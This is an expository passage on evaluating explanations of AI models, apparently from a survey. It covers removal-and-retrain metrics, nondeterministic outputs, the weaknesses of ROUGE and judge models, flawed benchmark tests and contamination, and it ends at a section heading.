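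An attribution that scores each of the four features by the exact drop from removing it alone has an infidelity of 0 when the evaluator removes one feature at a time. But removing its top two features lowers the model's output by only 0.70, so it has worse comprehensiveness than an attribution that ranks the last two features highest. A third attribution, which ranks the middle two highest, has the best sufficiency. The metrics disagree even though no measurement is noisy or mistaken. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the explanation's intended use must justify the choice of metric, which the section on checking benchmarks discusses.

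### The damaged-input problem

The fragment "but superb" may have scored 0.50 because the classifier's training data contained no reviews like it. Inputs with parts removed are generally unlike anything the model was trained on, so a drop in the score may mean that the removed parts were important, or only that the model handles damaged inputs badly.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how large this effect can be. Its image classifier was right on 76.68% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test set. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop was due to the unfamiliar damage rather than to lost information.

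Removing features without retraining the model can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Removing the useless features first still quickly ruined the original model's accuracy, as if they had been important. When the model was retrained, accuracy did not fall until all 12 useless features were removed.

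A more realistic replacement for the missing part would help, but each option has difficulties. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists zero, the average value, a value from another training example and a blurred image among the common choices. Replacing a loan applicant's income with the average could produce a surgeon with an unusually low income for the profession. Choosing a value that fits the applicant's other features avoids such cases, but the evaluator must estimate how the features depend on each other. The new value could also restore the information that the test was meant to remove, since a surgeon's income is fairly easy to guess.

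### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' own solution is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It lets a model get used to the damage before the evaluator measures anything:

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image by importance.
2. Replace the top 10% with the average colour, and make further copies of the dataset with 30, 50, 70 and 90% replaced.
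3. Train a new model from scratch on each copy.
4. Measure its accuracy on test images with the same share of pixels replaced.

A better explanation method causes a larger drop in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues repeated each training run five times, because retraining gives slightly different models.

Three methods then in common use were the gradient, guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient), and Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. On all three image datasets, removing the pixels these methods chose and retraining the model lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Without retraining, all three methods had seemed to work. A simple edge filter, which doesn't use the model, did about as well as they did or better.

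SmoothGrad, which averages the attributions of 15 noisy copies of an image, didn't help. Squaring the attributions before averaging them (SmoothGrad-Squared), or taking their variance instead (VarGrad), produced rankings far better than random. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why, but they observed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered across the image. A new model may be able to reconstruct scattered pixels from their neighbours. That can't be the whole explanation, because randomly chosen pixels are scattered too.

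ROAR also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 methods on three datasets and generated 540 altered datasets, including some for a variant that kept the important pixels and removed the rest. They trained five models on each, for a total of 2,700. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared only eight methods, at five levels of removal with three runs each. Even those 120 training runs were too many for ImageNet, so the researchers used CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller.

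The more serious objection is that ROAR tests a different model from the one the explanation describes. Suppose a bank's model uses income to make decisions, the explanation correctly marks income as important, and postcode carries almost the same information in the data. ROAR removes income and trains a new model, which learns to use postcode and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. An explanation that wrongly marked postcode as important would score equally badly, because the new model would then use income.

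Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ, but argue that a drop in accuracy after retraining still makes it very likely that the removed features were informative to the original model. If several features carry the same information, the accuracy curve should fall sharply once the last of them is removed. This answers part of the objection, because the curve can show that income and postcode are interchangeable in the data. However, it cannot show which of the two the bank's model uses, which a faithful explanation must identify. *GANMEX* (2020) accordingly describes ROAR as a better indicator of whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than of whether it explains a particular model.

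Later researchers found two further problems. The first is leakage of information through the shape of the removed region. If an explanation method marks a bird and ROAR paints over it, the grey patch is still shaped like a bird, so the new model can learn to recognise birds by their silhouettes. Its accuracy remains high, and the method gets a poor score even though it found the right pixels.

The second is a bias toward smooth heat maps. In the ROAR experiments of *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than the paper's own method. Once its maps were smoothed too, the paper's method did as well as the other two. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, since revised for a 2026 workshop) reports a persistent bias related to blurriness, both in ROAR and in ROAD, a variant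 without retraining. Part of a good ROAR score may therefore come from how the heat map looks rather than from the information it gives about the model.

### Fine-tuning once

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, tried to keep the benefit of retraining while avoiding the leakage and most of the computation. The evaluator fine-tunes the classifier once, on inputs with random parts masked, up to a fixed share of each input. To test an explanation, the evaluator removes a random selection of the features it marks as important, never more than that same share, and compares the accuracy before and after. The altered test inputs therefore resemble those used in fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning masks are random, they cannot leak information about the explanations, and the evaluator can use the same fine-tuned model to compare every method.

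To test the metrics, Zheng and colleagues created explanations with a known order of quality by mixing random noise into an established method's attributions, in steps from 0 to 100%. A working metric should rank the noisiest version last. The table shows how well each metric recovered the known order when the evaluator removed the important pixels. The signs are reversed from the original so that 1 means the correct order and −1 means the reverse order. Grad-CAM is a method that produces coarse heat maps, and CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are sets of small images. R-Fidelity is an earlier metric that uses random partial removal but no fine-tuning.

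| Images and explanation method | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

ROAR did worst on the Grad-CAM heat maps. On CIFAR-100 it ranked them in almost exactly the reverse order, with the noisiest first. F-Fidelity was the best or joint best in every row, although a score of 0.60 is far from perfect.

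The damage mattered less in other settings. When Zheng and colleagues kept the important pixels and removed the rest, all four metrics recovered the correct order on both sets of images. On short sentences from film reviews, plain removal was already perfect, so fine-tuning could not improve on it. But on sensor readings from boilers, keeping the important part was the harder test. F-Fidelity reached 0.86, compared with 0.22 for plain removal and 0.36 for ROAR. An evaluator can't assume that a metric that works on one kind of data will work on another, or that a metric that works when the important parts are removed will also work when they are kept, or vice versa.

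The noise experiment is a fairly easy test as well. It shows that a metric can distinguish an explanation from a badly corrupted copy, but a benchmark usually has to choose between two competent methods, which may differ much less. F-Fidelity also tests a fine-tuned model instead of the original. Fine-tuning presumably changes the model less than training a new one from scratch, but training on inputs with missing parts could make it rely on more features than before. This objection would not apply if developers trained with random masking from the start, because the evaluator could then explain and test the same model.

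### Removing part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, left the model unchanged and removed only part of the information about each word. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. For a soft version of comprehensiveness, they set some of these numbers to zero at random, zeroing more of them for words that the attribution marks as more important. For soft sufficiency, the important words keep most of their numbers and the others lose most of theirs. The soft versions also depend on the size of the attributions. If two methods choose the same two top words but weight them differently, ordinary comprehensiveness gives both methods the same score when it removes those two words, while the soft version can distinguish them.

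One test of the metrics paired each real attribution with a random one for the same input and counted how often the real one scored better. Across four text datasets and five attribution methods, that share rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

The improvement is statistically significant, but even the best of these metrics scored the real explanation higher only slightly more than half the time. Tied scores count as failures, which may partly explain why some shares are below one half. The real attributions may also have been little better than random ones. Hooker and colleagues had found Integrated Gradients, one of the five methods, no better than random on images. The experiment cannot show whether the metrics missed good explanations or the explanations were not good, because nobody knows which words the models really used.

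## Why a generated output cannot be matched like a label

The fidelity test for the bank's model compares two labels, and anyone can see whether both are "approve". *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that the comparison is just as trivial on multiple-choice benchmarks, where an answer is a single letter. It is much harder with generated outputs:

- A model summarises the earlier film review as "A weak story saved by its cast". The explanation is that the reviewer cared more about the acting than the plot. From this, a predictor writes "Strong performances make up for a thin plot". The two summaries mean nearly the same thing, but the only word they share is "a".
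- Someone asks whether to pack an umbrella for Bergen in October, and the model answers "Yes, October is very wet there." The explanation is that the model associates Bergen with rain. The predictor writes "Yes, and take waterproof shoes too." The umbrella matches but the shoes don't, and it is unclear whether that is a hit or a miss.
- An image generator receives the prompt "a dog on a beach". The explanation is an attribution that marks "dog" and "beach" as the important words. A predictor could draw a dog on a beach from that, but hardly a pixel would be the same.

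Generative tasks cause problems before the comparison in step 4. Step 1 of the test fixes the model and the inputs, but a generative model can give a different output each time it runs, and its input may include earlier turns of a conversation or web search results. The explanations collected in step 2 cover only some features of the output, so the predictor in step 3 has to invent the rest. The predicted output will then almost always differ from the real one in an exact comparison, and the score in step 5 will therefore be close to zero whether the explanation is good or bad.

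### No explanation fixes the wording

A yes/no label carries at most 1 bit of information. Language models generate text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 can carry up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so 100 tokens can carry up to about 1,560 bits. An uncompressed image of 512 by 512 pixels, with 24 bits of colour per pixel, takes up about 6.3 million bits.

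Real text carries much less information than the maximum, because most tokens are fairly predictable from the ones before. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible next tokens. Training models to follow instructions reduced it by a factor of 2 to 5 overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an output. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on science questions, it was 1.28. That is only about 36 bits over 100 tokens, but it is still equivalent to a choice among some 50 billion equally likely texts. In story writing, one tuned model had a branching factor of 2.17, or about 112 bits per 100 tokens.

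Even a very good predictor will therefore rarely match an output exactly. If it reproduces each of 100 tokens with probability 0.95, given that the earlier ones were right, it reproduces the whole text with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. To match half of all such texts, it would need to be right on 99.3% of tokens.

A perfect explanation would fail this test, because the reasons for a summary don't determine its wording. An explanation would pass most easily by quoting the output, which is the leakage problem.

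### The same input gives different outputs

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs should produce the same text, but in practice they often differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a Qwen3 model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were the same in every run. After that, 992 runs gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The most common text occurred 78 times, so even a predictor that produced it word for word would have matched only 7.8% of the runs.

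The same prompt can produce different outputs because computers round the results of additions. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum. A server processes many users' requests together, and the order of the additions depends on how many requests there are. The small difference in the sum can decide which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first, and the rest of the text depends on that token.

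Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured how much of this variation affects the answer itself. They ran five models ten times on multiple-choice questions at temperature 0. The table gives the share of questions on which all ten runs of GPT-4o agreed:

| Task | Same answer | Same text |
|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 99.6% | 46.0% |
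| Humorous edits of band and film names | 95.2% | 0% |
| Professional accounting | 66.7% | 4.6% |
| College mathematics | 50.0% | 0% |

In the first two tasks, nearly all the variation was in the wording, but in the last two, many of the answers changed as well. Longer outputs were generally less stable. These models are now old, but the distinction between a change in wording and a change in answer still matters. Atil and colleagues could tell the two apart only because they could extract an answer letter from each text, which is not possible with a summary.

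To tell whether a change to the input affected the output, an evaluator must therefore first measure the noise floor, which is how much the output varies when the same input is run again. Suppose an explanation attributes the gloomy tone of a review's summary to a complaint about ticket prices. The evaluator deletes the complaint, and the new summaries differ from the old ones by 0.34 on a scale from 0 (the same) to 1 (unrelated). If two summaries of the unchanged review already differ by 0.30 on average, the deletion accounts for only 0.04. The same noise puts a ceiling on scores in prediction tests, like the one Mayne and colleagues estimated.

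*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) describes a simple procedure for outputs that are numbers. The researchers ran 200 test prompts a second time with a different random seed, which determines the random draws, and used the average difference between the two runs as the noise floor. They measured a separate floor for another group of prompts, whose answers had a different spread. The same procedure would work for texts if the evaluator could measure how different two texts are.

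The noise floor may still be too low a threshold, because models also react to changes that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, which was not a statistically significant difference, so the first result alone doesn't show that gender influenced the diagnosis. When they applied the same comparison to an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The comparison still detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

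For the gloomy summary, the evaluator should therefore also paraphrase a passage about as long as the complaint, and check whether deleting the complaint has a larger effect. These tests only compare averages, though. The gender swap and the paraphrase may have changed the answers to different questions, so similar rates don't prove that gender never mattered for an individual patient.

Evaluators who run a model on their own machines can remove some of the noise. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. That version also makes runs repeatable above temperature 0 if the seed is fixed. The hardware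 must stay the same too, since *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that responses can change with the number and version of the processors.

Fixing the random seed makes a generated output repeatable, but the output can still depend on chance. When the evaluator edits the input, the same seed may lead to a different draw, so a single pair of texts can't show whether the edit or the draw caused the difference. The evaluator needs to compare outputs from several seeds to separate the two.

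Apart from rounding, a language model has a fixed mapping from an input to the probabilities of the next token, and only the choice of token from those probabilities is random. Kumarage and Saarela (2025), in *Explainability in Generative AI*, argue that traditional explanation methods assume a fixed mapping from input to output, which generative models don't have. *Explainable Generative AI* (2026) concludes that explanations should account for families of plausible outputs instead of justifying a single one. This overstates the difference from classifiers. LIME and the removal tests already work with a classifier's probabilities, so they can be adapted wherever the evaluator can obtain the probability of a text, as the section after next describes.

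### Choosing what to explain

Schneider points out that a classifier's label is a single decision, while a generated text or image involves many. For example, the film summary "A weak story saved by its cast" puts the plot before the acting, has a dry tone, is seven words long and leaves out the film's title. An explanation of the tone may be correct but useless for predicting the length. The evaluator must therefore decide which feature to test before collecting explanations.

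Schneider considers it nearly impossible for a user to understand the reasons for every detail of an output, and suggests that explanation methods could choose which features to explain, such as the most surprising ones. This may suit users, but in a benchmark it would let a method get a high score by always explaining something easy, such as why a summary is in English.

One way to make the question precise is to ask why the model produced one output instead of another. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, did this for single tokens. Given "Can you stop the dog from", the model GPT-2 continues with "barking". An ordinary attribution tends to give the most weight to "from", because the word after it has to end in "-ing". That is true, but "crying" and "walking" end in "-ing" too. A contrastive explanation compares the target, "barking", with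 a foil, such as "crying". One version deletes each input word in turn and calculates

importance = (drop in the target's score) − (drop in the foil's score)

With invented scores, the result might look like this:

| Deleted word | Drop for "barking" | Drop for "crying" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "from" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |

The ordinary method would rank "from" first, because deleting it lowers the score of "barking" the most. The contrastive method ignores "from", which supports both words equally, and picks "dog". When the foil was "walking", Yin and Neubig found that "stop" mattered instead, presumably because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

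Contrastive explanations of GPT-2 were tested on pairs of sentences in which a known word determines the correct grammar. For example, "teenagers" requires "themselves", not "herself". Contrastive explanations generally picked out the known word better than ordinary ones, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. This is only indirect evidence of faithfulness, since GPT-2 might have used other words to choose the right form.

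Yin and Neubig also had ten graduate students make a total of 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. Accuracy was 61.4% without an explanation, 64.0% with an ordinary gradient-based attribution and 65.6% with its contrastive version. The contrastive version's advantage was statistically significant but small, and the task favored it because it explained the choice between those same two words.

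Asking a contrastive question helps function-grounded evaluation because it turns an open-ended output into a choice between two options. An evaluator can ask why a summary is dry rather than enthusiastic, sort the summaries into those two groups, and apply the tests used for classifiers. The resulting score does not account for length or content.

The correct explanation can also depend on the foil, so two methods are comparable only if they explain the same contrast. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each output token has 49,999 possible foils, but testing them all may not be necessary. When Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 foils by the input words that mattered, similar foils often ended up in the same group. For the target "he", one group consisted of "she", "her" and other female pronouns. A benchmark could perhaps test a few foils from each group.

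### Conversations and tools

An output can also depend on earlier turns in a conversation. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the film review, complains that the summary is too long, and then receives "A weak story saved by its cast". An explanation based only on the review can't account for the new summary's length. The evaluator could delete the complaint to test whether it caused that length, but the conversation might then no longer make sense. Generating the later turns again would avoid this problem, but a single deletion may then change everything that follows, and a person or another model would have to play the user.

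Tools cause a similar problem. In one set-up that Schneider describes, a separate program searches the web and adds the results to the model's prompt. If the results change, the answer may change even though the model is the same. Replaying recorded results solves this as long as the search stays the same. If the test changes the user's question, it may lead to a new search that has no recorded results. The evaluator also has to decide whether the explanation is about the model or the whole system. "The answer came from the first search result" may be a good explanation of the system's answer, but it doesn't explain why the model used that result.

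### Does the evaluator need to know whether the output is good?

Schneider gives a simpler reason why function-grounded evaluation is difficult for generative models: "As automatic evaluation of outputs is hard, so is (function-grounded) evaluation of XAI". In other words, explanations are hard to score because the outputs often have no good benchmark.

The inference doesn't hold for faithfulness. The fidelity test on the bank's model never used the true labels, and Jacovi and Goldberg want wrong outputs explained in the same way as right ones. If a model summarizes a glowing review as "a hatchet job", a faithful explanation should lead a predictor to expect that mistake. The evaluator has to check whether the predicted summary agrees with the actual one, but not whether either is good.

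Bringing output quality into the test can even make the results misleading. *QUACKIE* (2020) points out that if a benchmark compares explanations with human rationales and includes the model's wrong predictions, a more accurate model will make the explanation method look better. Suppose a method agrees with the human rationales on 80% of the correct predictions and 30% of the wrong ones. The same method then scores 65% on a model that is right 70% of the time and 75% on a model that is right 90% of the time.

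Benchmarks for explaining generative models are scarce. Kumarage and Saarela's overview of nine review articles and *Explainable Generative AI*, Schneider's survey of 63 papers, both report that there is no standard way to evaluate such explanations. Schneider's survey is one of the nine articles, so the two reports are not fully independent. They also don't establish that benchmarks are scarce because outputs are hard to judge.

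An evaluator needs a valid way to compare two outputs. It should usually count two summaries of the same review as the same, because otherwise the model's own outputs would fail to match each other. It should also usually distinguish summaries of different reviews, or an explanation could pass without containing anything specific. For example, a rule that accepts any two summaries about films as the same meets the first requirement but not the second.

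Comparing outputs and judging their quality are different problems, and either can be harder. Critics may never agree on whether a poem is good, but anyone can check whether two poems are both sonnets. With computer code, comparison is often the harder problem. Running a program on test cases may be enough to show that it works well, but no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same.

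Schneider's inference does hold when evaluators compare outputs with the same tools they use to judge quality. To decide whether two summaries mean the same thing, they often use word-overlap scores or judge models, which were also developed to grade outputs. Errors in these tools, which the next section covers, then carry over to the explanation scores. The inference also holds when the explanation is about quality. A developer who asks why a model's summaries are misleading first needs to know which ones are.

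## Why reference answers, judges and tests for generative tasks are unreliable

A benchmark for a generative task needs a set of tasks and a way to score the outputs. Its builders can compare each output with a reference answer, which the benchmark treats as correct, or use a judge model, a language model that scores or compares outputs. If the output is code, they can also run it and test what it does.

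An evaluator of explanations needs the same tools to decide whether a predicted output matches the model's actual output, which serves as the reference answer.

### Reference answers

Schneider supports the claim that generative benchmarks are hard to design by citing a study in which people rated reference summaries below the model outputs that the references were supposed to grade. In that study, *Evaluation Metrics in the Era of GPT-4* (Sottana, Liang and colleagues, 2023), three reviewers rated four summaries of each of 100 news articles from CNN/DailyMail, a standard dataset. One summary was the dataset's reference, and the others came from ChatGPT, GPT-3 and an open model called T0pp. All three reviewers rated the references lowest on relevance, fluency, coherence and consistency with the article.

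| Summary | Average rank for relevance | Average rank for coherence | ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.33 | 1.00 | 25.72 |
| GPT-3 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 27.19 |
| T0pp | 3.00 | 3.00 | 31.62 |
| Reference | 4.00 | 4.00 | – |

ROUGE, in the last column, measures how many words or word sequences an output shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. It ranked the three models in the reverse of the reviewers' order.

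The film summaries from the previous section show how this can happen. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words. In its usual form, the score is twice the number of shared items divided by the total number of items in both texts. With "A weak story saved by its cast" as the reference:

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Strong performances make up for a thin plot" | 13 | 0 |
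| "A weak cast saved by its story" | 100 | 50 |

The first output has nearly the same meaning as the reference and the second has the opposite meaning.

Sottana and colleagues could not tell whether the metric or the references caused the mismatch with the reviewers. Better references would solve only part of the problem, because good human summaries also differ from each other. *References Matter* (2025) used three datasets in which several people had summarised the same document, and scored each person's summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L score, which is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, was only 25 to 29.

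In the dataset with eleven human summaries per news article, the highest and lowest ROUGE-1 scores among human summaries of the same article were about 35 points apart on average. The scores of different models' summaries spanned less than 20 points, though the two ranges aren't strictly comparable because the human and model summaries were scored against different sets of references. When the researchers used one randomly chosen human summary per article as the reference, the ranking of the models often depended on which summary they chose. Even so, 79% of the recent summarisation papers they surveyed used ROUGE.

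Scores also depend on the kind of reference. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers by researchers and by language models. The human summaries ranked first by ROUGE score when the reference was another researcher's summary, but last when it was the paper's abstract.

BERTScore, the second most popular metric, compares numerical representations of words in context, so it can give credit for synonyms. On the news articles, it ranked models about as consistently with one reference as ROUGE did with five to ten. Its rankings were also unstable on a dataset covering twelve genres, though that test included only four models. Even a stable ranking can be wrong. For individual summaries, the metrics in *References Matter* agreed weakly at best with human ratings, and the agreement was worse for current language models than for older systems.

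An evaluator who scores predicted summaries with ROUGE therefore can't expect a score near 100. If models varied as much as people, a perfectly good prediction would score in the twenties. Models seem to vary less, so it would probably score higher, but the evaluator has to measure how much higher by running the model several times on the same input. Scoring summaries of unrelated documents against each other would give a baseline for the low end.

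### Are human references worse than model outputs?

Later studies conflict on whether human references are better than model summaries. In *References Matter*, three students rated summaries of 48 documents from 1 to 5. Claude 3.5 scored higher than the human references on coherence (4.75 against 4.54), slightly higher on fluency and relevance, and the same on consistency. But *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across five datasets, raters ranked the human reference above a given model's summary 66 to 90% of the time. The references did better on informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better on coherence.

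The evidence doesn't fit very well with Liu and colleagues' suggestion that earlier studies favoured the models because raters who give a single overall preference are swayed by fluent writing. Sottana and colleagues' reviewers rated four qualities separately and still put the references last on every one, and Liu and colleagues' own raters preferred the human summaries overall.

A more likely reason is that the references differ. The CNN/DailyMail references are highlights that the dataset's makers scraped along with the articles, and nobody wrote them as reference summaries. When Liu and colleagues commissioned new human summaries, the human lead in informativeness and accuracy grew on every dataset. A finding that "models beat the reference" may therefore reflect one dataset more than how people and models compare in general.

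Results can also depend on what counts as an error. People often add background knowledge to a summary, and a check against the source alone treats these additions as fabricated. Under such a check, human summaries in a dataset of science articles rewritten for lay readers scored below the average of the five models. Their scores rose once Liu and colleagues checked the added claims against outside sources.

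Some researchers replace human references with summaries written by language models. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses such summaries, which are quick to produce and, according to earlier work it cites, often preferred to those of freelance writers. *References Matter* warns that this could introduce new biases, since text from language models is less varied. A small model that writes like the model behind the references would presumably score higher than it deserves.

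### Judge models

A judge model follows instructions to rate an output, pick the better of two, or determine whether two outputs match. Unlike ROUGE, it can detect that "Strong performances make up for a thin plot" means much the same as the model's actual summary.

In an encouraging early study, Sottana and colleagues added GPT-4 to a panel of three human reviewers. Agreement averaged 0.88 among the people and 0.70 with GPT-4 included, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, these figures compare rankings of whole systems after averaging over 100 texts, which hides disagreements about individual texts. The rankings also differed widely in places. On a text-simplification task, the human reviewers ranked the reference texts last for fluency, while GPT-4 ranked them joint first.

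*Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 to judge whether a cited source supports a sentence in a generated answer. On 160 items, the two models agreed closely with each other (a kappa of 0.83) but only moderately with human labels (about 0.47). They matched the human label in 93% and 88% of cases on short factual answers, but in only 58% and 63% on questions written by experts, not far above a coin toss. Agreement between two model judges therefore doesn't validate either of them, because they may share the same errors.

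The human labels can be unreliable too. *PromptOps* (2026) recommends comparing how closely a judge agrees with people to how closely people agree with each other, as Chen and colleagues did when they used GPT-4 as a predictor.

Known biases of judge models include favoring answers in a particular position (position bias), longer answers (verbosity bias), and the judge's own outputs or those of related models (self-preference). *PromptOps* cites earlier evidence that choosing a more capable judge doesn't remove these biases.

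A judge can give consistent verdicts and still have position bias. A judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw the same pair in the same order, but would reverse it if the evaluator swapped the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found severe position bias in two judges already in practical use, even though their test–retest reliability was above 0.95. The study also found that judges' raw agreement was tens of percentage points higher than their chance-corrected agreement, and that a judge's rank could differ by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

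The evidence on verbosity bias is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found very little of it in any of its judges, though it tested only one set of instructions for comparing pairs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that it varied between model families, so a correction designed for one company's judge may not work for another's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, found it to be stronger than position bias. An evaluator can measure it by padding some answers without changing their meaning and checking whether their scores rise.

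Liu and colleagues show that self-preference can change results. Their five models judged all the summaries, but the main results exclude each model's verdicts on its own summaries. Including those verdicts reversed some comparisons between human and model summaries. The same problem could arise in a test of explanations if the judge and the predictor came from the same model family.

Even an unbiased judge distorts the scores. Suppose it accepts 90% of the predicted summaries that truly match and 20% of those that don't. If the true share of matches is p, the reported share will be

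0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct summaries and 20% of wrong ones. An explanation method with 60% true matches then scores 62%, and one with 30% scores 41%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 21, but the better method still scores higher. If the weaker method leads the predictor to write longer summaries, and the judge accepts 50% of the wrong ones because they are long, its score rises to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.62, and the two methods tie. A judge's average accuracy is therefore not enough to validate a comparison, and the evaluator has to check the judge's errors separately for each method.

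### Executable tests

Code looks easier to score because anyone can run it. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a real problem in a software project, then runs tests on the model's changes.

The tests can also be wrong. For example, a task might ask for a program to refuse negative prices, while its test requires the exact error message "Price must be positive". A correct solution that displays "Negative prices are not allowed" would fail. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI deliberately chose suspicious cases, so this percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but those 82 problems alone make up about 16% of its 500. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro,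 a similar benchmark, were broken.

These faults could lead an evaluator to give an explanation undeserved credit. Suppose a predictor uses an explanation to write the program it expects from the model, and the evaluator counts a match whenever the predicted program and the model's actual program both pass or both fail. If a flawed test rejects nearly everything, two very different programs will both fail, and the explanation will be credited with a correct prediction.

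The evaluator can avoid errors from wrong expected answers by running both programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs. This doesn't require deciding what a correct program should return, but it can miss differences that appear only on untested inputs.

### Saturation and contamination

A sound benchmark can lose its value over time. It becomes saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that the remaining differences come mostly from noise or errors in the benchmark. It becomes contaminated when its tasks or answers enter the models' training data. Contamination is also called leakage, but it differs from the leakage in which an explanation includes the output.

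Flawed tests and exposure to the problems during training can both distort the same score. If the 82 flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected every solution except the one in the original project, a model that had never seen those solutions could score at most about 84%. A higher score would suggest that the model remembered some of them. This ceiling is hypothetical, since a flawed test may accept several solutions. However, OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

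A benchmark can be contaminated without anyone cheating. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that 38.2% reused data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, much of which may already have been in the training data. The review also describes how, if developers keep whichever training methods raise scores on a popular benchmark, those methods gradually become specialised for it, even if no model ever sees the questions. It cites a large drop in performance on newly written questions of the same kind as those in GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, as a likely sign of contamination.

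Contamination changes which explanation of a model's answer is correct. If a model remembers the answer to a mathematics problem, a step-by-step derivation may be valid mathematics but a false account of how the model got the answer. The predictor could also have memorised the benchmark, in which case even a good explanation would do little to improve its accuracy.

Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret and checking regularly for contamination. Using a program to generate new tasks can also help. For a fidelity test, the evaluator can just collect new inputs, because the outputs to predict come from the model itself.

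### What existing benchmarks measure

Bean and colleagues focused mainly on construct validity, which is how well a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. One of their examples is the AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how the model handles larger numbers.

Twenty-nine experts classified the 445 benchmarks, which came from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Their results suggest that many builders avoid the scoring problem by choosing tasks with short, fixed answers. Exact matching determined at least part of the score in 81.3% of the benchmarks and the whole score in 40.7%. Judge models were used in 17.1% and human ratings in 13.0%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

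In the review, 53.4% of papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Among the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and its data predate the most recent models.

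The large number of benchmarks therefore doesn't contradict Schneider's warning that the right one may not exist. Someone who wants to test explanations may find a benchmark with suitable text and a convenient score, but the score may not measure what they want to test.

### Whether a source supports a claim or caused it

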